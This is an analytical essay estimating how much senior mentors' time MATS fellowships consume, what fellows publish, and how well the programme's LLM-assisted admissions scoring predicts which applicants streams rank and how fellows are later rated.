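In its 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS heard that each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need very little supervision, which is why references matter.

This comes closer to the full claim about weak projects than anything in the mentor survey. An organisation that has the money for a junior researcher and still doesn't hire one has decided that leaving the position empty is better, whereas MATS's high bar is mostly a comparison between fellows. An employee is a bigger commitment than a fellow, though, because an organisation can't count on the arrangement ending after ten weeks. And some larger organisations told MATS that they had the capacity to take more people but that internal headcount limits stopped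 them.

When supervision is this scarce, a bad hire takes up time that senior people can't spare, so employers want evidence from someone who has seen the candidate work. They learned most from having worked with the person directly or from a trusted colleague's endorsement, and less from applications, interviews and even publications. The time a mentor spends with a fellow can therefore save other senior people time later, by helping them avoid a hire who would have needed constant help. The mentor's assessment is useful whether the fellow did well or badly, provided that the mentor is frank. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, because ordinary academic references are positive about everybody.

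Organisations disagreed about how long it takes to judge someone. Some found that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent people from those who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which could cover four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Short trials would make sense if a fellowship is mainly meant to identify good researchers, but they would not necessarily save senior time, since someone experienced has to watch the extra candidates.

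The interviews also suggest that AI tools are making senior people's time more valuable. MATS heard that experienced engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones do. Experienced engineers notice when generated code is poorly designed and tell the tool how to fix it, whereas juniors often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it. If so, an hour of a senior engineer's own work now produces more, so more is lost when that hour goes to helping someone else, and a struggling junior can create more for others to clean up. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experiments.

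Nanda was more encouraging to newcomers in his 80,000 Hours interview. He described language models as quite bad at expert-level work but pretty good at junior-level work, and said that anyone entering a field without using them was making a mistake. Newcomers can ask a model to test their understanding of a paper, criticise a draft or find earlier work on an idea. When a model answers a basic question properly, a senior researcher doesn't have to. The two accounts are compatible, because the same tools can reduce both the help newcomers need and the need for their work.

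The interviews are limited evidence. One person, John Teichman, conducted all of them and wrote the report, and MATS chose the organisations. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so it doesn't show how many of the 23 would rather leave a post empty than hire someone who needs supervision. It included fewer people from policy and governance than from technical work. MATS also trains the people whose job prospects it was investigating, and a shortage of supervisors is part of its own case for funding. When a reader asked how well the predictions in the previous report, from 2024, had held up, the reply was that MATS had not expressly checked, but that the report's broad categories of researcher still seemed sound. The remarks about coding tools are the most likely to be out of date, since they describe tools in use in late 2025.

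## Mentoring hours set against what fellows produce

The mentors in the winter 2023-24 programme said that another fellow would have slowed their own work, but not by how much. Their fellows' answers give a rough idea. According to Rocket and colleagues, fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with them, and a mean of 3.0. The totals below for the whole cohort are calculated from these averages and are not figures that MATS published.

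### The hours one cohort used

The programme ran for ten weeks, so the median fellow received 20 hours of mentoring and the mean was 30. Calculating the total requires the mean, because the median does not reflect how much time the most heavily supervised fellows got. At an average of 30 hours each, the 63 fellows received 1,890 hours, roughly one person's working year. Rocket and colleagues report 20 mentors in one place and 23 in another, so the average mentor gave between 82 and 95 hours, or eight to nine and a half hours a week.

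Some of those hours are probably counted more than once. In one stream advertised in MATS's *Summer 2026*, each fellow meets the mentor alone for an hour each week, and everyone attends a two-hour weekly group meeting. With three fellows, the mentor spends five hours a week, but the fellows would report nine in total. At least one team in the winter 2023-24 programme also planned meetings for its whole stream. Hours can also be undercounted, since a fellow who meets two mentors together for an hour may report one hour when the meeting took two hours of mentors' time.

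The fellows could only report time they saw, so their answers leave out the hours mentors spent reading drafts alone and choosing among 429 applicants. They also leave out the month of training that Neel Nanda gave 30 people, only ten of whom went on to the programme. Half an hour a week on each fellow's drafts and half an hour on each application would add about 530 hours. The answers also omit the four-month extension. MATS reports that 36 fellows joined it and that mentors usually met them less often than before. An hour a week for each of them would add another 600 hours. These guesses raise the cohort's total from 1,890 hours to about 3,000.

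### What an hour is worth

The closest estimate of what these hours are worth in money comes from a MATS survey about its research managers, staff who take over some of the planning, progress checks and problem-solving that a mentor would otherwise do. MATS asked mentors who had worked with these managers how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as the help, and how many extra productive hours it had given them. The average answers were $5,900 and 8.9 hours. Using the answers of mentors who had gained any hours, Rocket and colleagues calculated that the average mentor valued their time at $690 an hour.

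At that price, 20 to 30 hours of mentoring cost $13,800 to $20,700 per fellow, and the cohort's 1,890 hours cost $1.3 million. The fellow's stipend was $12,000, according to MATS's call for applications. So the mentor's time, which is in nobody's budget, would have cost more than the stipend.

The $690 figure is based on very few answers. The mentors' grant figures total $88,000 and average $5,900, so about 15 mentors replied, and fewer may have reported a gain in hours. Rocket and colleagues seem to have averaged each mentor's own ratio. If so, one mentor who gained a single hour and named $3,000 would have raised the average of 15 people by up to $200. But dividing the total grants by the total hours gives about $680, so outliers may not have mattered much.

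A bigger problem is that dividing the whole grant by the hours gained makes an hour look more expensive than it was, because mentors got more than hours from their research managers. One mentor said that the manager's weekly meetings brought up small problems and dissatisfaction that the mentor would otherwise have caught much later, or not at all. Some mentors who gained no hours still put a value on the help.

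The survey asked what the help was worth to the mentor, but v in the net-value formula is what the hour would otherwise have produced for the field. A mentor whose experiments would have changed how AI companies test their models may lose very little personally when those experiments come out late, so $690 could be far too low an estimate of v for that mentor.

The same retrospective shows how far survey prices can vary. By the method that gave $690 for mentors, fellows valued their own time at $160 an hour. But alumni of earlier programmes said that they would have attended for an average of $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have come for nothing. The questions differ, because people accept low pay for a programme they want to join, but the answers are still about twelvefold apart. It makes more sense to try several prices than to rely on one:

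| Price of a mentor's hour | 20 hours | 30 hours | Whole cohort (1,890 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160, the fellows' figure for their own time | $3,200 | $4,800 | $302,000 |
| $400, where 30 hours cost as much as the stipend | $8,000 | $12,000 | $756,000 |
| $690, the mentors' figure | $13,800 | $20,700 | $1.3 million |
| $2,000, for someone who thinks senior research is exceptionally valuable | $40,000 | $60,000 | $3.8 million |

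A fellow works about 400 hours in ten weeks, which is worth $64,000 at $160 an hour. The mentor's 30 hours, at $690 an hour, are worth about a third of that. At the survey's rates, then, a project that achieves nothing wastes more money's worth of the fellow's time than of the mentor's. The reason to worry about the mentor's time must be that senior hours are harder to replace.

The stipend has since risen. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives it as $1,600 a week for the twelve-week winter 2027 programme and says fellows will get at least one hour a week with a mentor. If fellows still average three hours a week, a mentor's time would have to be worth about $530 an hour to equal the stipend.

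### Later cohorts and other programmes

MATS now has more mentors per fellow. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and for summer 2026 it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The last column below assumes that every fellow still gets three hours a week from one mentor.

| Programme | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Hours a week per mentor |
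|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 to 23 | 2.7 to 3.2 | 8.2 to 9.5 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

If that assumption holds, the load on each mentor has more than halved, so each hour should also take less from the mentor's other work. Total mentoring time has still grown, because 120 fellows at three hours a week for twelve weeks would use 4,320 hours.

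The ratio may also have fallen because more mentors now share each project. In the largest stream that MATS advertised for summer 2026, every project has a primary mentor, and co-mentors attend meetings when needed. The stream opens with dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitching projects. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, meet their official mentor for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three. They are also likely to spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. That is ten hours of a 40-hour week, some of which must come from colleagues who aren't anybody's mentor.

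SPAR, another programme that matches newcomers with mentors for AI safety projects, is hard to compare with MATS. SPAR says its projects typically run for three months and receive 5 to 100 hours of work a week, but those are the whole team's hours. Its mentors also needn't be senior. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows can lead projects close to their own research, as can undergraduates in exceptional cases. The field may therefore give up much less for an hour of mentoring at SPAR than for an hour at MATS, though the help may also be less expert.

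A mentor who meets a team of five for one hour a week over three months spends about 13 hours on all five people, less than half of what the average MATS fellow received alone. A weak project then wastes less senior time, but the mentor also has less chance to notice which of the five is struggling.

### Hours per paper

When MATS announced its summer 2026 programme, it said that its 446 fellows over four years had co-authored more than 150 papers. That is about one paper for every three fellows, or 60 to 90 mentor hours per paper if each fellow got 20 to 30 hours, as in the winter cohort.

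Taken at face value, sixty to ninety hours is not much of a senior researcher's time for a paper. It is about two weeks, and few people can write a good paper that quickly. If a mentor needs 500 hours to write their own paper, that paper would have to be worth between five and a half and eight fellows' papers to be a better use of the mentor's time.

But the figure is almost certainly too low, mainly because it leaves out the extension. About 75% of fellows now stay for another six to twelve months, and MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. Much of the publishable work seems to happen then. Fellows in the 2024 extension told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from publishable results. If three quarters of fellows stay for six months and see a mentor for an hour a week, mentoring time rises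 to between 115 and 150 hours per paper. A mentor's own 500-hour paper would then only have to be worth three or four fellows' papers to be as good a use of time.

The calculation also applies one winter's hours to four years of programmes, even though the summer 2023 programme, for example, lasted eight weeks instead of ten. Some of the 446 fellows had only recently finished, so their papers had not yet appeared. MATS has since reported a total of more than 215 publications, though newer fellows will have written some of those. Some fellows may also have co-authored papers on projects that would have gone ahead without them. Together, these problems make the 60-hour figure a poor argument for expanding a programme, though they don't make mentoring look like an obviously bad use of time.

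The total number of papers also doesn't show how many fellows published anything. MATS tracks this, and the table uses figures from its *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which counts each fellow under the last phase they attended.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
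| Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |

In the winter 2023-24 cohort, 18 of the 51 fellows counted had no tracked publication about two years after the programme. The cohort had 63 fellows, and the other 12 may have returned for a later programme and been counted there. In every cohort, fellows who stayed for the extension published more often. That doesn't show that the extra months caused the difference, because MATS only admits fellows to the extension if their mentors endorse them. Rates for summer 2025 are lower partly because those fellows have had little time to publish.

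These rates depend on what counts as publishing. MATS says that about 75% of the winter cohort's extension fellows published something, but that figure includes blog posts and code. For peer-reviewed papers it gives 57%, which it describes in one place as a share of all extension fellows and in another as a share of those who published. If the second description is right, only about 43% of all extension fellows published a peer-reviewed paper. The surveys behind the report had 16 and 18 respondents, so either figure could be quite inaccurate.

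Halfway through the MATS programme, Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what each fellow could achieve within a year if the fellow wanted to. Mentors thought 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference. The share who later had any tracked publication was smaller. The question was about ability, and some fellows will have chosen to do something else, but the gap is still a reason to treat a mentor's mid-programme enthusiasm with some caution.

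### Careers, and who should get the credit

MATS mainly tries to bring people into the field, so papers are a narrow measure of its success. It does well at that main aim. In its 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, including 29% who did so independently, and MATS now puts the share of its pre-2026 alumni working in the field at 75%.

It is less clear how much of this is due to mentoring. MATS asked the winter 2023-24 fellows what they would have done without the programme. According to Rocket and colleagues, 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said they would have done it with one, so more than a third expected to work on alignment anyway. The programme had also accepted only 15% of applicants, and people that capable would often have found another way into the field.

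Alumni surveys probably add their own bias. According to MATS's breakdown, all ten people from the winter cohort who answered the 2025 survey reported a publication. In the tracker, the figure for the same cohort is 33 of 51, or 65%. The survey sample is very small, and the two sources may define a publication differently, but the difference fits MATS's warning that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

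The follow-up of the winter cohort's extension found weaker results, though they are perhaps more informative. Five months after it ended, 61% of the 18 respondents were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some related work, and 17% (three people) had found no job. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier AI company and succeeded, although many had hoped to. A third were doing independent research. That counts as staying in the field, but independent researchers may keep asking senior people for advice and grants, so it doesn't prove that their work has made up for the mentoring hours.

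A few outstanding results may matter more than any of these percentages. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have helped to found AI safety organisations or research teams, more than 30 in all. One is Apollo Research. MATS's announcement quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If he is right, and Apollo's work is worth more than one senior researcher's working year, Apollo alone justifies the mentoring hours of a cohort like the winter one.

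### What the weakest quarter used

In a discussion of its summer 2023 programme, MATS said that the top one to five fellows were plausibly responsible for most of the impact. That defends the programme as a whole, but it would also mean that hardly any fellow's impact was close to the average.

Suppose the winter cohort produced 100 units of value and the best five fellows accounted for 60 of them. The cohort returned 5.3 units per 100 mentor hours. The other 58 fellows used 1,740 mentor hours to produce 40 units, or 2.3 per 100 hours. If the mentors' own research would have returned 3 units per 100 hours, the programme was well worth running, even though most of its fellows returned less than that.

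If a quarter of the cohort produced nothing of value, neither research nor training, those 16 fellows would have used about 480 mentor hours, which cost $331,000 at $690 an hour or $77,000 at $160. That is about two hours a week for each of the 23 mentors. The loss might displace very little if those hours went to messages between meetings, but it could be serious if they fell in the middle of every Tuesday and ruined a day of experiments.

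The 480-hour estimate also depends on weak projects getting an average amount of attention. If mentors lost interest and gave those fellows two hours a week, the projects took 320 hours. If the fellows kept getting stuck and needed six hours a week, the projects took 960, and the other 47 fellows averaged about two hours a week each, which is still compatible with the reported median and mean. The published figures therefore can't show whether the weak quarter took a sixth of the mentors' time or half of it.

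It isn't clear which fellows would be in that quarter. A fellow without a publication may have learned a lot, or established that an idea doesn't work. Mentors' ratings are another possible measure, but they are close together. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the middle half of fellows in MATS's summer 2024 cohort scored between 6.4 and 8.1 out of 10. A fellow rated 6.3 would be in the bottom quarter but has not obviously wasted anyone's time. MATS (2026) also found that mentors' ratings of four different qualities mostly rise and fall together, as if each mentor had a single overall impression of the fellow.

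Scores for the research plans that fellows write during the programme rank them differently again. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared those scores with mentors' ratings in three cohorts and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship. The correlation between plan scores and whether a fellow later published was close to zero in every cohort. If the two are unrelated, perhaps four of the 16 fellows in the bottom quarter for plan scores would also be among the 16 least likely to publish.

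To settle the matter, a programme would have to record the hours spent on each project and have someone independently judge its quality. MATS reports ratings and publications, but gives mentor hours only as cohort averages.

MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 for the winter cohort, and Rocket and colleagues estimate that the saving paid for about 18 extra fellows. The budget stayed the same, but at 30 hours each, the extra fellows took about 540 hours of mentors' time. Their projects are the marginal ones in the strict sense, so comparing their hours and results with those of the other 45 fellows would come close to showing what the extra mentoring produced. However, MATS reports its results for all 63 together.

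## Admission records and whether weak candidates can be spotted early

Senior researchers would lose less time to weak projects if programmes could spot those projects before work began. The most detailed evidence on whether programmes can do this comes from MATS's summer 2026 admissions, the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of having each stream review its own.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

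The figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | Applicants left | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | A language model |
| Went on to streams | 804 | Mostly scores from a language model's grading |
| Got a test or interview, or a ranking | 519 | Streams |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | Streams |
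| Offered a place | 126 | The order of the streams' rankings |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list.

This analysis is unsigned. It belongs to a set of 31, dated May 2026, that also supplied the publication counts and mentor ratings for earlier cohorts. The set appears to be MATS's own work, because whoever prepared it had MATS's internal records and was designing the next round of admissions. One of the analyses cites an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which suggests that a language model did some of the work. The text and the tables disagree in several places. For example, the text says that about 600 people went on to streams, but the table lists 804. The 600 may refer only to the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models and has 638 people in the table.

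MATS's public pages confirm the outline of the admissions process. They describe multiple stages for 120 fellows and 100 mentors and give an acceptance rate of about 4 to 7%, which fits 126 offers from 2,203 applications (5.7%). There seems to be no independent confirmation of how many people each stage removed.

The first screen removed only 212 people. The second removed 1,187, and for the empirical track it relied on a composite score from 0 to 4:

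composite = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS weights the technical skill mark 50% on machine-learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. The research mark counts in full if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they want, but is multiplied by 0.85 if the experience is in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it is distant. An applicant with 3 for research, 2.8 for technical skill and 3 for soft skills scores 2.93 if their research is directly relevant and 2.33 if it is distant, so a good physicist can fall well behind an equally good researcher who has worked on language models.

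Together the two screens kept 1,399 applications, or 64%, from reaching mentors. At half an hour per application, that saved mentors about 700 hours if one stream would otherwise have read each application, or 2,100 hours if three would have. On the same assumptions, mentors spent between 400 and 1,200 hours on the remaining 804 applications. That is an average of four to twelve hours for each of the 100 mentors, but the load was uneven. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, one large stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together reviewed all of the roughly 600 empirical applicants and made six offers.

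### Whom the score kept out

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures the score by its AUC, the chance that a random applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a random applicant whom no stream ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For all 1,683 empirical applicants, the AUC was 0.82. This partly reflects the score's own effect on who reached a stream, because streams could not rank people they never saw, and those were mostly low scorers. Among applicants who reached a stream, the AUC was 0.68.

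Between 16 and 31% of the lowest three fifths of applicants reached a stream, according to MATS's own percentages, yet MATS concludes that essentially none did. The counts below are calculated from those percentages. They include more people at the stream stage than the funnel does, apparently because the two analyses define that stage differently.

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached a stream | Ranked | Ranked, as a share of those who reached a stream |
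|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Third | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

The low scorers who got through anyway give a rough idea of how many good candidates the filter removed. If streams had seen the other 892 applicants and ranked them at the same rates, they would have ranked about 80 more people. That is probably an overestimate, because MATS let some low scorers through for a reason, such as an excellent coding test. Streams would also have read about 11 applications for each of the 80, compared with 5.4 for each person they did rank. On these figures, the filter roughly doubled what mentors got from an hour of reading and removed at most about a third of the applicants they would have wanted.

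Even a third is a smaller loss than it sounds, because MATS already had 63 ranked applicants without a place. Accepting a rejected applicant would have displaced another applicant a mentor wanted, so the programme lost only the difference in quality between the two.

MATS proposes to go further and reject the lowest 30 to 40% of the people who now reach empirical streams, saying that this would drop nobody with a real chance. That conflicts with the figures in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, which cover 575 applicants divided into ten groups by score. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest group and 30% of the third lowest, a higher share than in any of the next five groups. Rejecting the lowest 30% would lose 32 of the 130 people whom streams ranked, or 25%, only slightly less than the 30% expected from rejecting the same number of applicants at random.

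Some of those 32 probably got in by a side door. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at people who reached streams without the necessary composite score:

- Streams ranked five of the 14 people whom MATS let through because their coding scores were in the top tenth.
- A language model recommended 118 others for particular streams (not counting Neel Nanda's), and streams ranked 13 of them.
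- Among people who had been through Nanda's own training, streams ranked eight of the 14 who had failed the composite cut and five of the nine who had passed it.

Nanda's trainees are the best evidence that the score can miss good people, since passing or failing made no difference to their chances. MATS replies that the 14 were clearly below the cut-off, but it gives the cut-off as 0.00 and their average as 2.12, so at least one number must be wrong. The trainees were not typical rejects, though, because Nanda runs a separate selection process and may have ranked some of them himself after seeing their work.

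The language model's recommendations were more reliable when negative. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams almost never ranked applicants the model had advised them to reject, but ranked only about 3% of those it had advised them to consider. The first result is weaker evidence of the model's skill than it seems, because each stream turns away nearly everyone, so random rejections would also mostly be right.

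MATS could measure its mistakes directly by sending 50 randomly chosen rejected applications to streams, unlabelled and mixed in with the other applications. Reading them would take 25 hours, at half an hour each.

### Predicting how fellows turn out

A stream's ranking of an applicant is still only a guess about how they will do. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. The data covered coding scores, education and relevant experience. For the last two cohorts, it also included central reviewers' marks for research independence, publications, technical skill and motivation.

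| Cohort | Fellows | Share of the variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 57 | 7.7% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 33.9% |
| Early 2026 | 55 | 26.4% |

The text says that application data consistently explain less than 25% across cohorts, but two of the three figures are higher. The writer may have meant the average, which is 23%. MATS's summary, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, also gives different sample sizes for the first two cohorts, 37 and 58.

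The percentages probably overstate the predictive value of the application data, because MATS seems to have measured each model's fit on the same fellows it used to build the model. Measured this way, a model with many inputs and few people will appear to explain some of the variation even if the inputs are random noise. With nine inputs and 55 fellows, random numbers would explain about 17% of the variation on average. With five inputs and 57 fellows, they would explain about 9%, which is more than MATS found for winter 2024-25.

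There is also a bias in the other direction, called range restriction. Mentors only rated people who got in, and those people resemble each other much more than the applicants did. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professionals, who are nearly all tall, it predicts much less. Let c be the correlation between a score and performance among all applicants, and let u be the spread of scores among fellows divided by the spread among applicants. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among fellows is

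c × u / √(1 − c² + c²u²)

A programme that took the top 6% by score alone would have a u of about 0.4. In such a programme, a score with a correlation of 0.5, which explains 25% of the differences among applicants, would explain only about 5% of the differences among fellows. The effect was presumably weaker at MATS, which also chose people on other grounds.

So these ratings are weak evidence about the people MATS rejected. Applicants who would have needed help every day are missing from the data because MATS didn't admit them. MATS nevertheless concludes that the best an application rubric can do is identify people who are unlikely to succeed. That is plausible, but a study of only admitted fellows can't show it.

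Range restriction also complicates the case against coding tests. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that scores on the CodeSignal test predicted who got in, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 in the same three cohorts. The scores' correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS treats this as strong evidence for dropping the test or giving it less weight. But people who got in with low coding scores usually had another strength, such as good research, which would hide the value of coding skill among those admitted. The test may also be too easy to separate the best applicants. Rocket and colleagues report that 40% of the people accepted in winter 2023-24 had perfect scores. One mentor who took low scorers and turned down someone with a perfect score later wished for applicants with more programming experience.

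For winter 2027, MATS asks all applicants to take a 20-minute reasoning test, and it still gives a coding assessment of three to five hours to empirical applicants who get far enough.

It is too early to say whether the language model's grading predicts performance better than the earlier reviewers did. In the cross-cohort summary, a simplified version of the 2026 rubric explained about 5% of the variation in earlier fellows' ratings, compared with about 17% for the reviewers' marks. MATS considers the comparison unfair because it used only part of the rubric. Ratings for the summer 2026 fellows did not yet exist when MATS did the analysis.

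### Tests, tasks and trials

A longer test shows more of how somebody works, but the time has to come from somewhere.

| Filter | Applicant's time | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test | 1.5 to 5 hours | The programme, for the test |
| Research-taste test | About 1.5 hours | Whoever marks it |
| Take-home engineering task | 5 hours | Whoever marks it |
| Nanda's research task | About 10 hours | Whoever reads the results |
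| Nanda's training phase | About a month | Nanda, who teaches, and the funder of the stipends |
| Four-week trial | About 160 hours | An experienced supervisor, and whoever pays the candidate |

The research-taste test gives applicants an invented research problem and asks them to propose hypotheses and decide what to check next. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that among the 393 people who took it in summer 2026, it predicted the streams' choices about as well as the composite did. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should work better than using either alone. But MATS flagged 24 people for cheating with AI tools. They averaged 64, as high as the people MATS graded as exceeding expectations, and streams still ranked three of the 24. Achim's model of peer review found that an early signal helps if applicants can't fake it, and an unsupervised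 written test no longer meets that condition unless the programme is good at catching cheats.

The 87 people who finished the take-home task for the stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI spent about 435 hours on it in total, or 73 hours for each of the six offers. MATS could learn almost nothing from their composite scores about how well they would do (a correlation of 0.05). Range restriction applies here too, since all 87 had already passed several filters.

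Nanda's ten-hour task shifts almost all the work to applicants. If 100 people do it and each result takes 15 minutes to judge, the applicants spend 1,000 hours and the mentor spends 25. This may be good for the field if a mentor's hour is worth far more than an applicant's, but it saves the applicants no time. The task also favours people who can spare ten hours over people with a demanding job or children.

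Nanda's training phase takes more of everyone's time, and more money. In winter 2023-24 he gave his 30 trainees three weeks of lectures, discussions and live demonstrations of research, then had them work in pairs on a two-week project. He chose ten to continue, mostly based on that project. Twenty-four trainees received a stipend of $4,800, about $115,000 in all if each got the full amount, according to Rocket and colleagues. Rocket and colleagues think the training was probably worthwhile even for those who went no further, and point out that many people asked to attend even with no chance of a place. Other mentors can also use the results of the trial. In summer 2026, another mentor, Arthur Conmy, planned to interview people from Nanda's project round whom Nanda could not take, according to MATS's description of Conmy's stream.

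The four-week trials that some organisations suggested to MATS would use more senior time per candidate than any written test. At three hours a week, each candidate would take 12 hours of a supervisor's time, so ten would take 120. Ten full twelve-week fellowships take 360 hours, but the trial saves time only when weak candidates leave at the end of it, so the programme would save very little if most candidates did well and stayed on. Candidates would also take a risk. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes having to leave a master's programme and cancel housing within days of getting an offer, and fewer people would do that for a four-week trial with no promise of a place.

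The same applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on the autumn 2026 application, more than half of it writing 4,500 words of answers for nine streams, and thinks about 24 hours would have been enough. *Applying to MATS* put the first form for summer 2026 at one to two hours. If all 2,203 applicants that summer spent two hours on it, and the 804 who went on to streams spent 16 more on tests and written answers, the total would be about 17,000 hours. That is four times the 4,320 hours of mentoring that 120 fellows would get at three hours a week. In winter 2023-24, fellows valued their own time at $160 an hour and mentors valued theirs at $690. At those rates, the applications and the mentoring would each cost just under $3 million. Most applicants would value their time at less than admitted fellows did, and some learn from the exercises. Even so, any estimate of a programme's cost to the field should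 include these hours, especially since some applicants are already doing useful research.

### The people strict filters turn away

The objection to this filtering is that it rejects people who would have done well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many leave places unfilled. Zurek thinks that programmes with thousands of applications spend too little time on each one, and that even the best assessments predict candidates' performance only moderately well. The data on acceptance rates and unfilled places come from Zurek's own research, which was unpublished at the time.

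A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of lost talent by itself, because the rate depends on how many unsuitable people apply. People also apply to more than one programme, and someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five has a 14% chance of getting into at least one, though in practice the same weakness may count against them everywhere. The autumn 2026 applicant had no machine-learning experience on their résumé and a coding score of 435 out of 600, which they believed was among the lowest. They had already failed to get into two other fellowships, and eight of the nine MATS streams they applied to rejected them, but the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them.

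That may have been luck, or the streams may have wanted different things. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports that in summer 2026 the correlation between a stream's rankings and the composite score ranged from −0.60 to 0.88 across 25 streams, with an average of about 0.15. Many of those streams ranked only five or six people, so chance alone could produce much of the spread. Either way, a rejection from one stream is weak evidence about whether the next should consider the candidate.

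Unfilled places are more worrying, because no other applicant gets the place. A programme that leaves a place empty has decided that none of the remaining applicants is worth a mentor's time, and it is right only if its reviewers can tell who is. Zurek suggests that some governance programmes may have trouble finding applicants who meet the basic requirements, in which case leaving a place empty makes sense. But if reviewers with a few minutes per application missed someone good, the mentor loses a fellow and the field may lose a researcher.

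The usual reply is that a few people produce most of the value, so a programme should concentrate on finding them. Rocket and colleagues give this as their first reason for a difficult application process, which they say must be able to distinguish between the very best applicants. But MATS's 2026 analysis of mentors' ratings describes detailed ranking within the top fifth as "largely guesswork". If that is right, a strict process can't make that distinction, however many tests it includes.

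If a few people account for most of the value, that becomes an argument against a strict filter. Suppose that one applicant is worth 100 ordinary fellows, and that a filter rejects a third of the people mentors would want. If it is as likely to reject this applicant as any of the others, the expected loss is 33 ordinary fellows, more than a quarter of a MATS cohort. Filling the place from the waiting list no longer makes up for the loss. Exceptional people may well score higher than good ones, which would make the loss smaller, but MATS has no data on that for the people it never admitted.

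Some remedies take almost no senior time. Zurek proposes that programmes share the names of applicants who nearly got in, with the applicants' consent, and let those applicants go straight to interviews at other programmes. After summer 2026, MATS had 63 such applicants on its waiting list. For each one, at least one stream had read the application and wanted to work with the applicant, so another programme could start from that list instead of reading hundreds of new applications to find people as good.

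## Studies of supervision and peer review in science

MATS has published nothing that shows how taking on a fellow affects a mentor's own research, because its surveys only record what mentors thought they would lose. Academia has better records. Databases list who supervised each doctoral student and what the supervisor went on to publish, and journals and conferences count their submissions and reviewers.

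### Chinese students and their American advisors

The most useful study of how students affect an advisor's output is *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China* (Borjas, Doran and Shen, 2017), which examines how an influx of Chinese students affected the publications of mathematicians who were already established. China sent almost no students to American universities between the 1950s and the late 1970s. After Deng Xiaoping opened the country in December 1978, the number of mathematics doctorates that American universities gave to Chinese students rose from 65 in 1980 to 381 in 1990.

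The new students tended to choose advisors of Chinese heritage, whom the study identifies by surname. They also clustered in departments where such advisors were already active. Borjas and colleagues therefore compared three groups of advisors before and after 1989, the first year they expected the new students' work to show up clearly in print.

| Advisors | Number | Papers a year before 1989 | Change in papers per decade, relative to the comparison group |
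|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese heritage | 219 | 1.5 | about 1.7 more |
| Others, in departments that attracted many Chinese students | about 800 | 1.4 | over half a paper fewer |
| Others, elsewhere (the comparison group) | about 4,500 | 1.4 | |

An extra 1.7 papers in a decade is a gain of about 11%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 3.4 papers, but it hardly changed when the study allowed for a separate trend in each university. Citations per paper didn't change noticeably in any group.

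This need not contradict the idea that students take time from their advisor's research, because the advisors of Chinese heritage did not take on many more students than they would have done anyway. Their average rose from 0.17 graduating students a year before 1989 to 0.26 afterwards, but the other advisors' average also rose, from 0.18 to 0.23. Relative to the comparison group, the average advisor of Chinese heritage graduated 0.077 more Chinese students a year and 0.050 fewer others. The net difference is one extra student in nearly 40 years, which could easily be chance. These advisors therefore differed from the comparison group mainly in who their students were, and the hours they spent on supervision presumably grew about as much.

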